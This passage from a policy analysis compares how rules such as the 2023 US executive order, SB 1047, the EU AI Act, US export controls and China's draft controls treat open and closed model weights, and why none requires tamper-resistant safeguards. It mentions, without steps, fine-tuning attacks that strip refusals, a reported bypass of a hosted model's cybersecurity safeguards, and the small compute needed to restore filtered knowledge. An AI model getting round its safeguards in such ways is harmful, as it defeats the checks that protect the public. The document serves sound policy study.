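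If an equally capable model is already available, controlling a new one may be ineffective, but that doesn't make the new model harmless. Suppose two models would each help a small group build a biological weapon. Once the first is online, publishing the second may add little danger, but the existing danger remains. If officials then call the second model safe because it passed an availability test, they mislead the public about the risk and may lose interest in measures that could still reduce it, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

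The finding may also apply only to a ban on releasing a particular model's weights. Even if publishing the second model's weights adds little, its developer can still be asked to keep hazardous data out of the next version, and hosts can still be asked to monitor their customers. The availability argument gives no reason to stop measuring what models can do, since without those measurements nobody could tell whether the next model is better than the existing ones or only equal to them.

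## Which tests have governments and developers used for model weights?

Governments have mostly used capability to decide which models to control, often with training compute as a proxy, and have then made exceptions for weights that are already public. Some rules also mention how easily people can modify a model, usually as a reason to judge it by what it could do afterward. None of the published rules below makes tamper resistance a condition of release, although a voluntary European code comes close.

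| Rule | Main test | Treatment of open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Capability, including after easy modification | Same as closed weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Risk of severe harm, above a compute and cost threshold | Developer also answers for most modified copies | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Capability, presumed from compute | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | In force |
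| US export rule, January 2025 | Compute | Exempt once published | Removed in November 2026 |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Apparently capability plus a way around the safeguards | Concerned hosted models only | Revoked after 18 days |
| US voluntary review, August 2026 | Hacking capability | Reportedly exempt | Final but unpublished |
| China's export controls, October 2026 | Type of technology | Exempt if already public | Draft |

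### Capability behind safeguards

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the US government about their "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit," a high level of performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so a company still had to report a model that it had trained to refuse such tasks.

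The phrase "easily modified" recalls condition (b) of the Cryptography Note, under which a product that users cannot easily change may escape control. In the order, however, the phrase could only bring more models into the definition, and safeguards did not exempt a model, however durable they were. Roughly, the test was whether h(M, b₁) reached T, where b₁ is a small budget for changing the model. A model that had never learned the dangerous material could still fall outside the definition, as long as nobody could easily teach it that material.

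The order required companies to file reports, but they did not need permission to release anything. Until officials wrote a more technical definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The government had defined the hazard by a model's capabilities, but it based the threshold on training compute because companies could calculate it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

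California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who used more than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on the duties of a developer.

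SB 1047 would have given companies a reason to build tamper-resistant models, because anyone publishing a very capable model would have had to consider how others might modify it, and durable safeguards would have reduced the risk from those changes. But a developer could also have met the standard with a model that had little dangerous capability and no durable safeguards. The bill also partly applied the availability test, since it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

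Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires much less of developers. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, whether or not they release their weights.

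### A licence for closed weights only

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied export controls to model weights. It created a new category, 4E091, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would generally need a licence to send these weights abroad, and the bureau would normally refuse one. An exception let companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories hold the weights in most of the world without a licence, if they met security conditions. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

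One of the bureau's reasons was modifiability. It explained that developers build in safeguards against dangerous uses, and that with access to the weights "it is easier to remove these safeguards". Yet the rule exempted published weights, whose safeguards anyone can remove. The bureau's reasons for the exemption did not concern how well an open model's safeguards hold. It knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, and it considered that, for now, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks.

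The reasons for the exemption were temporary, but it had no upper limit on training compute. It would have covered the published weights of a model trained with ten times the threshold. The bureau said the government would continue to monitor the risks of open models and consider what to do if those risks grew, but by then it might have been too late to control the model that led the government to reconsider.

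A second exemption, based on availability, covered closed models that were less capable than the best published model, since a thief or hostile government would have no incentive to steal something weaker than what it could download. Officials would compare capabilities using a combination of widely used benchmarks. The bureau also set the main threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because of availability. It thought controlling models below that threshold would be ineffective, even though some had "concerning capabilities", because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

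The examples below are invented. They assume that the best published model is as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Model | Training operations | Licence needed to send the weights abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | 5 × 10²⁵ | No, because it is below the threshold |
| Closed model B | 2 × 10²⁶ | No, because people can download something better |
| Closed model C | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes, unless the recipient qualifies as a US or allied company |
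| A copy of C whose developer has published the weights | 5 × 10²⁶ | No |

The last two rows describe the same weights. The developer would need a licence to send them to a Brazilian company, but could have posted them for anyone in Brazil to copy. Encryption rules treat published source code similarly. The result is harder to defend for weights, because the bureau's main worry was that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to the model.

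The rule also exempted versions fine-tuned from published weights, up to a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The bureau wanted to leave room for beneficial fine-tuning, but the allowance was far more than is needed to make a model more dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest run meant to teach filtered models the missing biology took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual formula of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a millionth of the allowance.

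### How the export rule ended

The controls on weights probably never had much practical effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. But the department did not formally repeal the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that ignoring it carried some risk.

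The bureau finally removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule keeps export controls focused on chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights and says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers abroad.

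The United States no longer has a general export control aimed at model weights, open or closed. Chip controls can slow a foreign company that wants to train a powerful model or run one for many customers, but they don't depend on the model's safeguards.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are models with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The European Commission can also add a model that used less, so the rules can still cover models whose training methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

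Because the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, a model might meet it one year and not the next, even if its dangerous capabilities haven't changed. Anyone worried about biological weapons would want a fixed threshold instead.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, don't have to supply some of the technical documentation that others must. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, including with adversarial methods, and reduce the risks, as developers of closed models must.

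These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines was due to begin a year later. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though that would have little effect on weights people had already downloaded.

People who modify a model may take on duties as well. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small companies that adapt a model to their own work. It also misses most harmful changes, since the biology run from *Deep Ignorance* took about 0.06% of the compute used to train the model. The guidelines measure how much compute the modifier used, which is a poor indication of whether the result can do something dangerous that the original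 could not.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes nearest to a modifiability test. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and to consider how they release the model. A signatory that publishes its weights therefore cannot treat refusals as adequate just because they work in a hosted service. But this requirement is part of a wider assessment of whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code sets no minimum durability score, and a model too weak to pose a serious risk would not need durable safeguards.

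### The order to Anthropic

The US government's only known order against particular models in 2026 concerned hosted ones. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down. Anthropic said the order applied even to its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

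Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says these safeguards limited certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's position.

If Anthropic was right about the reason, the order is the closest any government has come to restricting a model because its safeguards failed. This was a case of bypassing the safeguards without changing the weights. Capability must have mattered too, because the order did not cover Anthropic's less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, even though no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The bypass was presumably worrying because of what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

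The department revoked the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. In January 2025 the department had chosen not to restrict access over the internet, reasoning that such access let people benefit from advanced models while limiting the risk. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls the order's controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Khawam asks what legal basis there was for treating access to a hosted model as an export.

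The order has two weaknesses as a precedent for open weights. It was a letter to one company, with no published criteria that other developers could apply to their own models. It also worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off. US export rules generally don't cover published material, so a similar letter about weights that were already online would have had little effect.

### A review that leaves out open models

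President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites people familiar with the framework who said it covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking capability. Companies are supposed to submit such models voluntarily. The framework leaves out American open-weight models, although officials might review them later if their capabilities jump.

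*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported the exemption. The government has not published the text that would confirm it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported in September that the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that in October the public did not know which models it covers.

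As reported, this is a capability test followed by an exemption based on how the developer releases the model. The exemption makes little difference while open models trail closed ones, because a model well behind the best in hacking would not count as state-of-the-art anyway. If an American open model caught up, however, the government would review an equally capable hosted model but not the open one, which could never be withdrawn. That would reverse the usual argument that open release should have a lower threshold.

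MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They were responding to hints from officials that the United States might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but went too far by getting open models exempted from safety reviews. He reads the exemption as covering Chinese models too, whereas Xinhua mentions only American ones. He would require any model sold in the United States to pass a review first, which he thinks would also give the government more leverage in talks with China.

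The reviews may not be entirely voluntary, because companies know what happened to Anthropic in June. That pressure works best on companies that host a model and could lose it.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals to replace this arrangement with a statute. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. This is broadly a capability test, though much would depend on how the regulator defined "dangerous". None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

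Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If that included publishing weights, officials would decide before publication, after which a decision could no longer have full effect. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less about what an open model would have to achieve.

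The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Its effect on open weights would depend largely on whether that liability covers versions that other people have retrained. If it did, developers would have a financial reason to make safeguards harder to remove, even without a rule requiring it. They might also stop publishing the weights of their best models.

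### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

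The exemption resembles the American one for published material, but the two treat a new release differently. Under the US rule of January 2025, publishing the weights exempted them from the controls. The Chinese draft exempts what is already public, and its simplified licensing suggests that the final rules might require a company to get permission from officials before publishing a restricted model for the first time.

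*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, says the draft controls signal a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open models. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China also seems to want to keep valuable technology from competitors as well as prevent misuse, so a refusal would not necessarily mean that officials thought a model dangerous.

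The draft could still affect safety rules in other countries. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, and American developers can point to those releases when they argue that a new model adds nothing. Fewer Chinese releases would weaken that argument.

### What developers do

Developers who publish weights have mostly decided what to release based on what a model can do and what is already available. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines did it with Inkling. Neither company relied on its model's refusals being hard to remove.

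Z.AI also responded to capability when it staged the release of GLM-5.3. It held back the weights because the model, a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2, had become better at hacking. If another company had done the same fine-tuning with less than a third of GLM-5.2's training compute, the European guidelines would not normally have treated that company as the provider of a new model, however good the result was at hacking.

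Meta seems to have used a similar test and reached a different decision. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, on the blog consensusdrift, quotes an assessment, apparently of one of Meta's own models, that placed the model above a "high risk" threshold before any safeguards. The assessment concluded that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The 2023 executive order also disregarded safeguards when defining which models were dangerous, but Meta appears to have done so voluntarily.

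These decisions are voluntary, and a company can change its threshold when a competitor publishes a better model. Özcan and colleagues want release to depend on "demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure". If that means proof of safety, current tests can't provide it.

### Free speech and national dependence

Any American rule that requires a licence to publish weights could face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

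Encryption software is the obvious precedent for controlling weights. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government said it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", and the export rules still used those words in 2025. The court's reasoning applies less clearly to weights, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn their author's ideas, although researchers do study them. A capability test at least matches the government's argument about function. A rule that restricted weights because people can edit them would be harder to defend on that ground, because studying and altering a work is part of what a free-speech claim would try to protect.

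Restrictions would also affect countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. According to consensusdrift, six national projects in one index, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, built their models wholly or partly on those of the French company Mistral. If Meta publishes fewer of its best models, many such projects will have to build on another developer's models.

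### Why tamper resistance is missing

Compute thresholds are common because developers can calculate a model's training compute before releasing it. Exemptions for published material are also common, because export law already had them and officials see little point in controlling what anyone can copy. Tamper resistance has no such precedent in export law, and there is no standard measure of it that a regulator could put in a statute. A developer required to prove that its safeguards were durable would probably fail.

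That may change if the methods improve. The European code already calls for signatories to consider fine-tuning attacks. Under the code or a law like SB 1047, safeguards that withstood such attacks would count as evidence that a capable model's risk was acceptable. Neither would stop a developer from publishing a harmless model whose refusals anyone could remove.
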